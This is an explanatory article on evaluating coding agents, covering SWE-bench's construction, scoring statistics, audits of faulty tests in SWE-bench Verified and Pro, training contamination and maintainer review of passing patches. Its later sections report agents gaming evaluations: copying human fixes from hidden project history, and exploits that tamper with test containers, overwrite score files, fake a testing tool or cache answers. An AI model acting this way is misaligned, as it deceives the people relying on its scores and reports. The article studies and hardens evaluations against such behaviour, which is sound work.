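# Evaluating language models on complex, multi-step software engineering tasks

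## What a software engineering evaluation consists of

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text, including computer code. Programmers first used these models to finish a line of code or write a single function. They now give whole jobs to *coding agents*, which are systems built on a language model that read a project's files, edit them, run its tests, and try again when there are errors. An agent sometimes takes hundreds of actions before reporting that the work is done.

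In an *evaluation* of a coding agent, researchers give the agent a software task under controlled conditions, let it work, and check what it produces. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of such tasks that different groups can run to compare results. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and people cite them as evidence in debates about how capable or dangerous AI has become.

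### The parts

A software engineering evaluation has six parts: a codebase at a fixed version, a request, a sealed environment, an agent, a budget and a grader.

A *repository* holds a project's files and the history of every change to them, and each saved state in that history is a *commit*. Anyone who finds a fault or wants a new feature can file an *issue*, a written report that other people can comment on. A developer with a solution submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that the project's maintainers may accept, or "merge". The change is written as a *patch*, a text file listing the lines to remove and add. A *test* is a short program that runs part of the code on a known input and compares the result with the correct one.

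The evaluator picks one commit, so that every agent starts from identical files, and writes or borrows a request, the text that tells the agent what to do. The agent then works inside a container, an isolated copy of an operating system with the project already installed. The isolation is partly for safety, because model-written programs are often wrong and running them puts the host machine and its network at risk (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*).

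The other reason is to keep the answer away from the agent. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes agents that used ordinary commands to find the human solution in the repository's history or download it from GitHub, the website that hosts most open-source projects. CAIS therefore hid the real history, substituted one with a single commit, and blocked GitHub's addresses. It also gave each task eight processors, 16 gigabytes of memory and a 100-minute limit. Such limits make up the budget, which may also cap the money an agent spends or the number of tokens (word fragments) it reads and writes.

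The agent consists of a model and a harness. The *model* is the trained language model, which can only turn text into text. The *harness* is the program around the model that gives it tools, manages what text it receives and controls when it runs again. In each cycle, the harness sends the model the request and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model responds with a command, such as "open this file", and the harness executes it and adds the output to the record. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the budget runs out.

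Finally, the *grader* decides whether the attempt succeeded. It may be a set of hidden tests, a written rubric, a human reviewer or some mixture. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. A travel agent may end with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Likewise, a coding agent's closing message is part of the transcript and doesn't establish that the code works.

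### Building SWE-bench from resolved issues

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that most later benchmarks copy or react against. It draws on the archives of open-source projects for both tasks that real developers had faced and an automatic way to check the answers.

SWE-bench starts from roughly 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. It keeps a pull request only if the maintainers merged it, it resolved an issue, and it changed the project's test files, which leaves 11,407 candidates. It splits each candidate into the changes to test files, called the *test patch*, and the remaining changes, the human fix, called the *gold patch*. The request is the text of the issue plus any comments posted before work on the fix began, since later comments might give the solution away. The starting codebase is the commit just before the pull request.

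Jimenez and colleagues then ran the tests twice, once without the human fix and once with it. A test that failed without the fix and passed with it is a *fail-to-pass* test, which checks that the problem in the issue is gone. A test that passed both times is a *pass-to-pass* test, which checks that older behaviour still works. They removed every candidate that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install and run. They also removed those whose tests called a function first named in the human fix, since nobody could guess the name from the issue. That left 2,294 tasks.

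To grade an attempt, the evaluator restores the starting codebase, adds the hidden tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The attempt succeeds only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. A patch that does not apply scores zero.

The median task has a 140-word issue and a codebase of about 1,900 files and 400,000 lines. The human fix typically changes about 15 lines in one function, with one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests to check it. The coding is therefore usually short, and much of the difficulty lies in finding where to make the change. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, working without a harness from files that a search program had picked. By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened in 2024, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer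 measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also announced there that it would stop reporting the benchmark because of faulty tests and leaked solutions.

### One small bug, graded

In a hypothetical example, an online shop splits its product list into pages. A function calculates the number of pages by dividing the number of products by the number per page and dropping the remainder. With 10 products and 3 per page, it returns 3, so the tenth product never appears. A customer files an issue: "The last product in the catalogue is missing."

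The human fix rounds up instead of down. The pull request adds a test for 10 products to the project's existing tests for 9 products and an empty shop. An agent that sees only the issue and the code concludes that a page is missing and makes the function add one to its old answer. In a second attempt, the same agent rounds up, using a different formula from the human's.

| Test (3 products per page) | Original code | Human fix | Attempt 1: add one | Attempt 2: round up |
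|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 products need 4 pages | fail (3) | pass | pass | pass |
| 9 products need 3 pages | pass | pass | fail (4) | pass |
| 0 products need 0 pages | pass | pass | fail (1) | pass |

Attempt 1 fixes the problem the customer complained about but still fails, because the shop now shows an empty page at the end of some catalogues. Jimenez and colleagues label this outcome "Breaking Resolved". Attempt 2 succeeds even though its text differs from the gold patch, because the grader compares only behaviour.

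### Turning verdicts into scores

The *solve rate* is the share of attempts that the grader counts as fully successful. Evaluators must decide how to score attempts that produce no answer. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, which documents a widely watched ranking of coding agents, gives zero to any attempt that crashes, runs out of time or ends because the model refused on safety grounds. Its current version, from November 2026, averages three attempts at each of 322 tasks.

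*Partial credit* gives an attempt some of the marks for incomplete work. Awarding it by the fraction of tests passed is badly misleading. On a task with one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests, an agent that changes nothing passes 51 of the 52 tests and scores 98%. Better schemes weight the checks. FrontierCode, one of the benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index, gives zero to an attempt that fails any blocking check, and between 70% and 100% to one that passes them all, depending on the non-blocking checks. A score of 60% therefore means something quite different on a benchmark with partial credit than on an all-or-nothing benchmark.

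Because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, researchers also report *pass@k*, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k attempts. Chen and colleagues gave the standard way to estimate it. Run the agent m times on a task, count the c successes, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, drawn at random from the m, are all failures. With 3 successes in 10 attempts and k = 2, it is 21/45, so pass@2 is 53%. The evaluator then averages over tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, Chen and colleagues' 2021 model solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure assumes that something can pick out the one good answer, which the hidden tests can do in an evaluation and a user often cannot.

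The opposite measure, written *pass^k*, is the share of tasks on which all k attempts succeed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports both measures for DeepSWE-preview, a mid-sized open model, on SWE-bench Verified. Its solve rate was 34.4%, its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. All three figures describe the same agent on the same tasks, so someone can make the agent look better or worse by choosing which one to report.

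A score also needs a *confidence interval*, a range that allows for chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. If an agent tries each of n tasks once and solves a share s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% confidence interval is s ± 1.96 standard errors. An agent that solves 60% of 500 tasks has an interval from about 56% to 64%. On the current Terminal-Bench, which has 66 command-line tasks, the same score has an interval from about 48% to 72%.

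Even that can be too narrow, because the formula assumes that tasks are independent, and 850 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. An agent that handles Django well will probably do better on many of those tasks. Miller found that this kind of grouping more than tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

A model's score can vary by chance between runs on the same tasks, as well as with the choice of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve configurations ten times each on the same 500 tasks, and each configuration's best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory removes randomness from its choice of words, did not close the gap. The runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and later steps built on those early differences.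 *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports their calculation that detecting a real gain of two points takes about nine runs, and one point about 36. Many announced improvements are only one or two points and are based on a single run.

### What the score belongs to

A score reported as "Model M scored 65%" is the score of an agent, which is the model running in a particular harness with particular settings. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) collected the entries on Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard that used one model, Claude Opus 4.6, in nine different harnesses. The scores ranged from 58.0% to 79.8%, a gap that the model cannot explain because it was the same in every entry. The harness may not explain the whole gap either, since different organisations submitted the entries and may have chosen different settings. Artificial Analysis now labels each row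 of its ranking as an agent variant and lists different reasoning settings as separate rows.

*Measured performance* is what a model did under the conditions of one evaluation, while *capability* is what it can do under the best conditions anyone could arrange. *Elicitation* is the effort to arrange those conditions, through repeated attempts and better prompts, tools and budgets. A capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is "just a claim about a testing configuration" (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

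In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky separated competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a child may fail a psychologist's test because she misunderstood the question. The distinction is hard to apply to models, though. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". It isn't obvious what trying means for a model, and "reliably" is hard to reconcile with pass@k. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has the capability if the best conditions include a good checker, but lacks it if reliability means succeeding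 unaided.

A case from outside programming shows how much a model's score can differ from its ability. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, gave a model further training and saw its score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, fall by almost half. The model often gave the right answer but then kept writing, which made its reasoning look damaged. An error in training had left out the signal that teaches it to stop. When they restored the signal without changing the training data, the score rose from 25 to 66, higher than before the extra training.

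### The billing migration

Evaluations have controlled conditions that most real work lacks. Suppose a developer asks a deployed coding agent to migrate a company's billing service to a new framework, the ready-made code on which the service is built. The agent works for a while and reports success, but when the developer puts the new version into use, invoices stop going out.

A model may fail at this kind of work because it lacks the ability, or for at least four other reasons, each a fault in a different part of the set-up.

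| Explanation | What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | The migration is sound. The password for the payment provider had expired, and the old version would have failed too. | Judge the same code by another method |
| Poor request | The developer did not mention that a program elsewhere depends on the old service's address. | Repeat with a fuller request |
| Weak tools or too small a budget | The agent had no access to a test database and never ran the invoicing code. | Repeat with better tools or more time |
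| Bad luck | The agent usually manages this migration and went wrong this time. | Repeat with nothing changed |
| A real limit of the model | The model would fail however well anyone set up the work. | Improve everything else and see whether the failure remains |

One failure cannot decide between the five explanations. Suppose that under "bad luck" the agent succeeds three times in four, so a failure had a probability of one in four. Under each of the other four explanations, a failure was close to certain. Seeing the failure therefore makes bad luck about four times less likely relative to each of the others than it was before. It doesn't change how likely the other four are relative to one another, because the failure was equally likely under all of them.

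Bad luck can plausibly explain a failed run. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one agent, with the same setup and a deliberately mid-range model, on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16, although its overall score barely changed. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, one model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another.

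The developer could rerun the migration from the original code. One success would show that the request, tools and budget were sufficient at least once, and would be strong evidence that the task is within the model's ability. Five failures in a row would make bad luck an unlikely explanation, since an agent that succeeds three times in four would fail five times in a row only about once in a thousand. They would not show that the model was at fault, however, because an expired password or a missing database would also stop the agent every time. According to Anthropic's guide, when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

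## Wrong verdicts from faulty tests, remembered answers and gamed graders

One explanation for the failed billing migration was that the new code was sound and something else stopped the invoices, which would make the verdict on the code wrong. Graders in evaluations make mistakes too. They can fail work that does what the request asked for (a *false rejection*), which makes the agent look weaker than it is, or pass work that doesn't (a *false acceptance*), which makes the agent look stronger than it is.

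The effect on a score is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent does the job properly on a share c of its attempts, and the grader rejects a share r of those good attempts and accepts a share a of the bad ones. The solve rate is

s = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a.

Suppose a grader rejects 20% of correct solutions (r) and accepts 10% of incorrect ones (a). An agent that solves 60% of tasks then scores 52%, and one that solves 50% scores 45%. The gap shrinks from ten points to seven, but the better agent stays ahead because both face the same error rates. If the weaker agent games the tests so that the grader accepts 30% of its incorrect solutions, it scores 55% and takes the lead.

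### Tests written for one particular fix

SWE-bench and many of its successors use tests that developers wrote to check a fix they already had, so the tests may depend on details that another correct solution would not share.

OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes and can also draw diagrams of it. An issue asked for the diagrams to show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The human fix introduced a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name but the issue never mentions. If an agent adds the type hints to the diagrams using a differently named function, the import causes an error and the agent fails before any test of the diagrams runs. The task was in SWE-bench Verified, though engineers had screened that subset for unfair tests.

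OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes another case. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored its `copy` option. The maintainers decided to phase the option out, and the test passes only if the function issues a warning in the exact words they chose in the pull request, which the agent cannot see. An agent could reasonably make the option work instead, and it would fail the test.

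Tests can also cover more than the request does. In SymPy, a mathematics library, one pull request fixed three separate faults in a function, and its tests check all three. The SWE-bench task describes only one of them. OpenAI's models often fixed that fault but failed the tests for the other two.

### Two audits of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for problems like these. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the request was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 was enough to flag the task. They flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear requests and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the sample for one of these reasons or another serious fault, and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

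The rule is designed to discard too many tasks rather than too few, so 61.1% is not an estimate of how many SWE-bench tasks are broken. If each of the three developers independently flagged 27% of tasks, 61% of tasks would get at least one flag, since 1 − 0.73³ = 0.61. In practice, people who look at the same bad test will tend to agree, so a typical developer probably flagged between 27% and 61% of tasks.

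GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified, the cleaned-up version, using the best harness available for each. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the rise. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible tasks.

It had not removed all of them. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. That is 27.6% of Verified. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team rechecked whatever they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

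| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behaviour that the request omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. The 59.4% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are one cause of such failures. This selection also means the audit probably missed most tests that accept wrong patches. Those tests make it easier for a model to pass, so most of them would be among the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't review. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, cite a separate check which found that the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks accepted wrong patches.

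### SWE-Bench Pro and its audit

When OpenAI stopped using Verified, it told other developers to use SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025 to try to fix the known problems. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases, with human fixes that average 107 lines across four files. To make unclear requests clearer, people rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on what the tests check. The request also states any function names the tests depend on.

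Scores on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though not all of that rise was progress. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, reports 23.3% as GPT-5's score at launch, but Deng and colleagues' own table lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on the same tasks with its reasoning setting on high. By September 2026, the best score a developer had reported for its own model was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Morph, which sells tools for coding agents.

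By then OpenAI had also retracted its advice to use Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on the requests, the tests and models' attempts. Coding agents then investigated each flagged task inside its codebase, where they could run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process marked 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming a view before they saw the filter's analysis, and marked 249 as broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so both counts could be too low. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

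It sorted the flaws into overly strict tests, underspecified requests, misleading requests and low-coverage tests. The first two had already been found in Verified. A misleading request points the agent towards something the tests reject. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the request in a task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, specified one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed.

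Low-coverage tests cause false acceptances, because they check too little of what the request asked for. In the page-count example, a grader with only the 10-product test would have accepted the patch that always adds a page. The engineers found this flaw far more often than the agents did. They made it their main complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% for the agents. (Code that passes thorough tests may still be code that no maintainer would merge, which is a separate problem.)

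Datacurve, a startup, had checked Pro's verdicts on individual attempts. As VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports, it drew 30 Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. Measured against those judgments, Pro's graders accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time and rejected correct work 24% of the time. The two figures add up to about a third, the overall share of wrong verdicts Datacurve reports, so they appear to be shares of all attempts. If so, the errors partly cancel, and Pro's scores were on average about 15 points too low.

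These numbers warrant some caution because the judge was itself a model, 30 tasks is a small sample, and Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. But Datacurve released its tasks and the full record of its agents' attempts, so others can check the comparison.

### Ambiguity as part of the job

One objection to these audits is that real requests are vague, and much of a software engineer's work is figuring out what someone meant. A benchmark that excludes every unclear task may therefore exclude the hard part of the job. Deng and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that real tasks can be underspecified and that it would be interesting to run Pro without the requirements they added.

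The investigating agents in OpenAI's audit had access to the codebase so that they could distinguish true underspecification from ordinary ambiguity, which an agent can settle by reading nearby code and following the project's conventions. For example, if every similar function in a project returns an empty list when there is no data, an agent should do the same without being told. The wording of the scikit-learn warning was truly underspecified, because an agent could not have found it by reading the code.

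So the reply is a good argument for using vague requests, but it does little to defend graders that accept only one of several reasonable answers. An engineer who received the scikit-learn issue could ask the maintainers what they wanted, or she could guess and take a minute to change the message if a reviewer objected. An agent on SWE-bench has no one to ask and fails if it guesses wrong, so the test measures luck or prior knowledge of the answer more than judgment.

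A benchmark can keep its requests vague and still grade the solutions more fairly. In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), requests for new features read like ordinary messages from a colleague. A second agent follows instructions written by experts to produce tests that fit whatever solution the first agent submitted. However, the grader then includes a model, which can make mistakes. People also won't always agree on what an agent should have inferred. On Pro, the engineers' view of what was wrong with a task matched the agents' in 74% of cases.

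### Scores higher than the share of sound tasks

A model's score of 80.3%, or 587 of the 731 tasks, is odd if around 30% of Pro's public tasks are broken. The agents' count leaves 531 sound tasks and the engineers' leaves 482. Even if the model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'.

Lenient tests account for some of these passes. The engineers' main complaint about roughly 69 tasks was low test coverage, and a model could have passed all of those tasks with incomplete work. Even if it did, at least 36 passes were on tasks whose main flaw should have made them harder to pass.

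A model also passed faulty tasks on Verified. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 95.5% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about 22 failures in 500 tasks. OpenAI had found 82 of the tasks faulty and called them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or human. Even if all of the model's failures fell on those 82 tasks, it passed about 60 of them.

Calling broken tasks impossible may be too strong, because a model that knows a project's conventions will sometimes pick the function name the tests require, and one that writes thorough code may fix a related fault that nobody mentioned. But a model can also pass a broken task because it saw the answer in training or looked it up during the attempt.

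### Answers remembered from training

*Contamination* occurs when a benchmark's tasks or solutions appear in a model's training data. It is hard to avoid when the tasks come from popular open-source projects, since AI companies train their models on the same code. Remembering a solution is especially useful on a faulty task, because the model can recall details that the request left out.

OpenAI noticed the problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the request does not mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and it included the parameter in its solution.

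OpenAI then looked for contamination across the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task, including the human fix, and up to 15 turns to try to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce them. One judge model rated how much each response revealed. For the worst cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed the details. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the issue and the fix from only a task's identification number.

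This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. A model may recite a fix that it could have written unaided. To measure the effect, a developer can recalculate the score without the suspect tasks. Anthropic did something like this for Claude Opus 4.7 and reported that the model's lead over the previous version held. But as *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* points out, Anthropic didn't publish the recalculated score or say which tasks it had excluded.

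Another way to look for contamination is to compare scores on public and private tasks. Pro has 276 private tasks from codebases that Scale AI bought from startups and never released. In 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting scored 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the private ones. By September 2026, the top scores in Scale AI's own runs were 61.5% and 51.5%, according to Morph. The gap may come from contamination, or the private tasks may just be harder because they come from different companies' code, which is how Deng and colleagues explain it. A fairer comparison would use the 858 other tasks they hold back, which come from other open-source projects and were built to resemble the public ones.

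Pro's public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage commercial use of the code in training. This seems to have helped somewhat, as OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of recall on Pro than on Verified. No model reproduced a complete fix on Pro, although the benchmark had a different leak.

### Answers looked up during the attempt

CAIS found that agents could copy the human fix from the project history that came with each Pro task. NIST, the US government's standards agency, calls this *solution contamination*, which means that an agent uses information that would not be available in the setting the evaluation is meant to imitate. The definition is useful because looking things up is normally good practice. An engineer who finds a published fix for her bug should use it, but if the bug is new, the commits that fix it do not exist yet.

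Agents differed greatly in how often they copied the fix, and such differences can reverse a ranking. VentureBeat reports that in Datacurve's sample, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did so in more than 12% of attempts. These attempts accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and about 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models copied the fix about 1% of the time, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

Later figures are higher. The coding-tool company Cursor built an agent to review other agents' attempts and found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on Pro came from retrieving the fix (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). When Cursor deleted the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell by 14 points and GPT-5.5's by one (Hyrax, 2026). *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports a 21.5-point gap between ordinary and protected runs for GLM-5.2.

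In Cursor's tests, Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved about two-thirds of the tasks on which it copied the answer, and copied because that was easier. Copied answers made up 63% of its successes. That is about 44 points if Cursor's unprotected score was similar to the 69.2% Anthropic reported, but removing access to the answers lowered the score by only 14 points. An evaluator can therefore infer almost nothing from a copied answer about whether the model could have done the work.

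Hiding the project history is difficult. CAIS warns that more capable models may find ways around its protections. The AI company Poolside became suspicious when one of its models suddenly went to the top of the Pro leaderboard without similar gains elsewhere. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* traces the jump to the project history, and adds that blocking this route exposed several deeper ones, some of which no change to the benchmark could block. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a stricter set-up that removes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off all network access.

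Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its ranking in June 2026 because of the copying. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Other differences between the two benchmarks may explain some of that change. Artificial Analysis has since changed the ranking again and now uses neither benchmark.

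### Attacks on the grader

*Reward hacking* means satisfying the grader without doing the intended work. An agent that copies the fix still submits working code, but in the extreme case there is no solution at all. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. It worked because the graders ran their tests inside a container that the agent's patch could alter, and accepted the results without checking them.

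Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, list attacks that beat early versions of their own graders. In one, the submitted code left a program running in the background that overwrote the score file. In another, a fake copy of a standard testing tool reported every test as passed. In a third, code submitted for a task that asked for faster encryption stored its answers to earlier inputs and returned them when those inputs were repeated. This made one function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution.

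The builders found these attacks while trying to harden the benchmark, so the attacks show what is possible but are weak evidence of what agents do unprompted. *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of 20 very long tasks, gives some idea of that. Its builders had people attack the tests before release and added several layers of protection. Agents still tried to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of attempts, a figure that includes failed exploits (*SWE-Marathon*, 2026).

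### Grading the grader

Benchmark builders can test a grader the way they test any other program, by giving it inputs for which they know the right answer. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) is a set of 100 tasks that working engineers wrote for the benchmark instead of taking them from old pull requests. Every grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched code and a change that does nothing. For nearly half the tasks, the grader also had to accept alternative solutions, which exposes false rejections, and reject lazy and deliberately dishonest patches, which exposes false acceptances.

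Zhang and colleagues add a way to test a grader's checks. They delete one check and see whether the verdict changes for any of their sample solutions. If it doesn't, the samples are too weak to show whether that check works. They also run everything three times to catch graders whose verdicts vary between runs.

Zeng and colleagues try to prevent mismatches between the request and the grader by deriving both from the same document. For example, when a task is to upgrade a program to a new version of the Lua programming language, the agent gets the official specification and the grader runs the official tests. To prevent tampering, they grade a copy of the agent's work in a separate container, rebuild the program from source, and run it without permission to read the expected answers or write the score.

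The developer with the broken billing service can use the simplest of these controls by restoring the old version, which used to send invoices, and running the same check on it under current conditions. If it also sends nothing, the fault probably lies outside the new code, for instance in the expired password. If it works, she has ruled out that kind of wrong verdict. She should also confirm that her check can fail, because a test that passes even with the billing service switched off would have passed almost any migration.

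### Audit trails and interested auditors

Most of the people who audit these benchmarks have something to gain. OpenAI created Verified and competes on every benchmark it reviews. When the company rejected Pro, its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on that benchmark, against 80.3% for Anthropic's best model. The audit came out alongside the launch of OpenAI's next model, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Scale AI, which makes Pro, also sells evaluation services to the companies it ranks. Datacurve publishes DeepSWE, and Cursor uses its own benchmark, CursorBench, to promote its model.

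That does not make their findings wrong. Datacurve and Cursor both found widespread copying on Pro, CAIS published examples of agents doing it, and Poolside reported it about its own model, even though doing so was not in its interest. The exact share of broken tasks has less outside support, and OpenAI has not released the information others would need to check it.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an *audit trail*. It would record how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests depend on, what the builders did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, it would also give a separate score for those. OpenAI released its reviewers' ratings in 2024, but Ganhotra notes that neither of its 2026 audits included labels for individual tasks.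 Without those labels, outsiders can't recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone.

Ganhotra would hold companies' internal benchmarks to the same standard. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on one called Expert-SWE without saying what was in it. Keeping tasks secret is the surest protection against contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting them. Pigott compromises by publishing 24 of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks, with their graders and results, and withholding the other 76. Outsiders can look for faults in the published tasks, but they have to trust that the rest are of the same quality.

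## Passing tests and producing acceptable work

A grader can assess behaviour without error and still pass code that a project's maintainers would reject. Maintainers have to read, extend and repair the code for years, so they look at more than whether it works today. A patch is *mergeable* if they would accept it without changes.

### A passing patch that maintainers would refuse

In the earlier example of the online shop, a rounding fault in the page count hid the last product. Suppose a third attempt at the fix counts the pages by repeated subtraction:

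```python
def page_count(products, per_page):
    pages = 0
    while products > 0:
        products = products - per_page
        pages = pages + 1
    return pages
```

With 3 products per page, this gives 4 pages for 10 products, 3 for 9 and none for an empty shop, so it passes all three hidden tests. But it introduces a regression, a fault in something that used to behave properly. If a shop owner mistakenly sets the number of products per page to zero, the new loop never ends and the shop hangs, whereas the old code would stop with an error message.

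A maintainer would have other complaints. The project already has a function that rounds up, but the agent did not use it. The agent also reformatted 300 unrelated lines in the same file, which makes the real change hard to find, and it left out the changelog entry that the project requires for every fix. The test it added checks that 9 products need 3 pages, which was already true before the fix, so the test would not catch the bug if it came back.

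Changes outside the scope of the request can make a patch incorrect. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that passed all the developers' tests, and traced 36.4% of the definitely incorrect ones to faulty extra changes. Useless tests are also common. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied coding agents' fixes meant to make open-source software faster, and found that in 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code.

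### Maintainers' verdicts on passing patches

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared test results with human review. Its *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic harness on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

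METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none of them mergeable. Four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and one didn't do its main job properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. This estimate is rough, covers only four patches, and comes from people who did not maintain the projects.

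For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects, scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 tasks, written by agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR removed leftover debugging files beforehand and told the reviewers to ignore missing tests, both of which favoured the agents.

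The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68%, although their projects had merged all of them. METR therefore treats 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divides the agents' acceptance rates by it.

METR's headline finding is that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Its figures imply that maintainers accepted about three in eight. If a good patch has a 68% chance of acceptance, about 55% of the passing patches were good enough (0.375/0.68). Across all attempts, including those that failed the tests, the agents scored 35 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests, or 24 points lower after the same adjustment.

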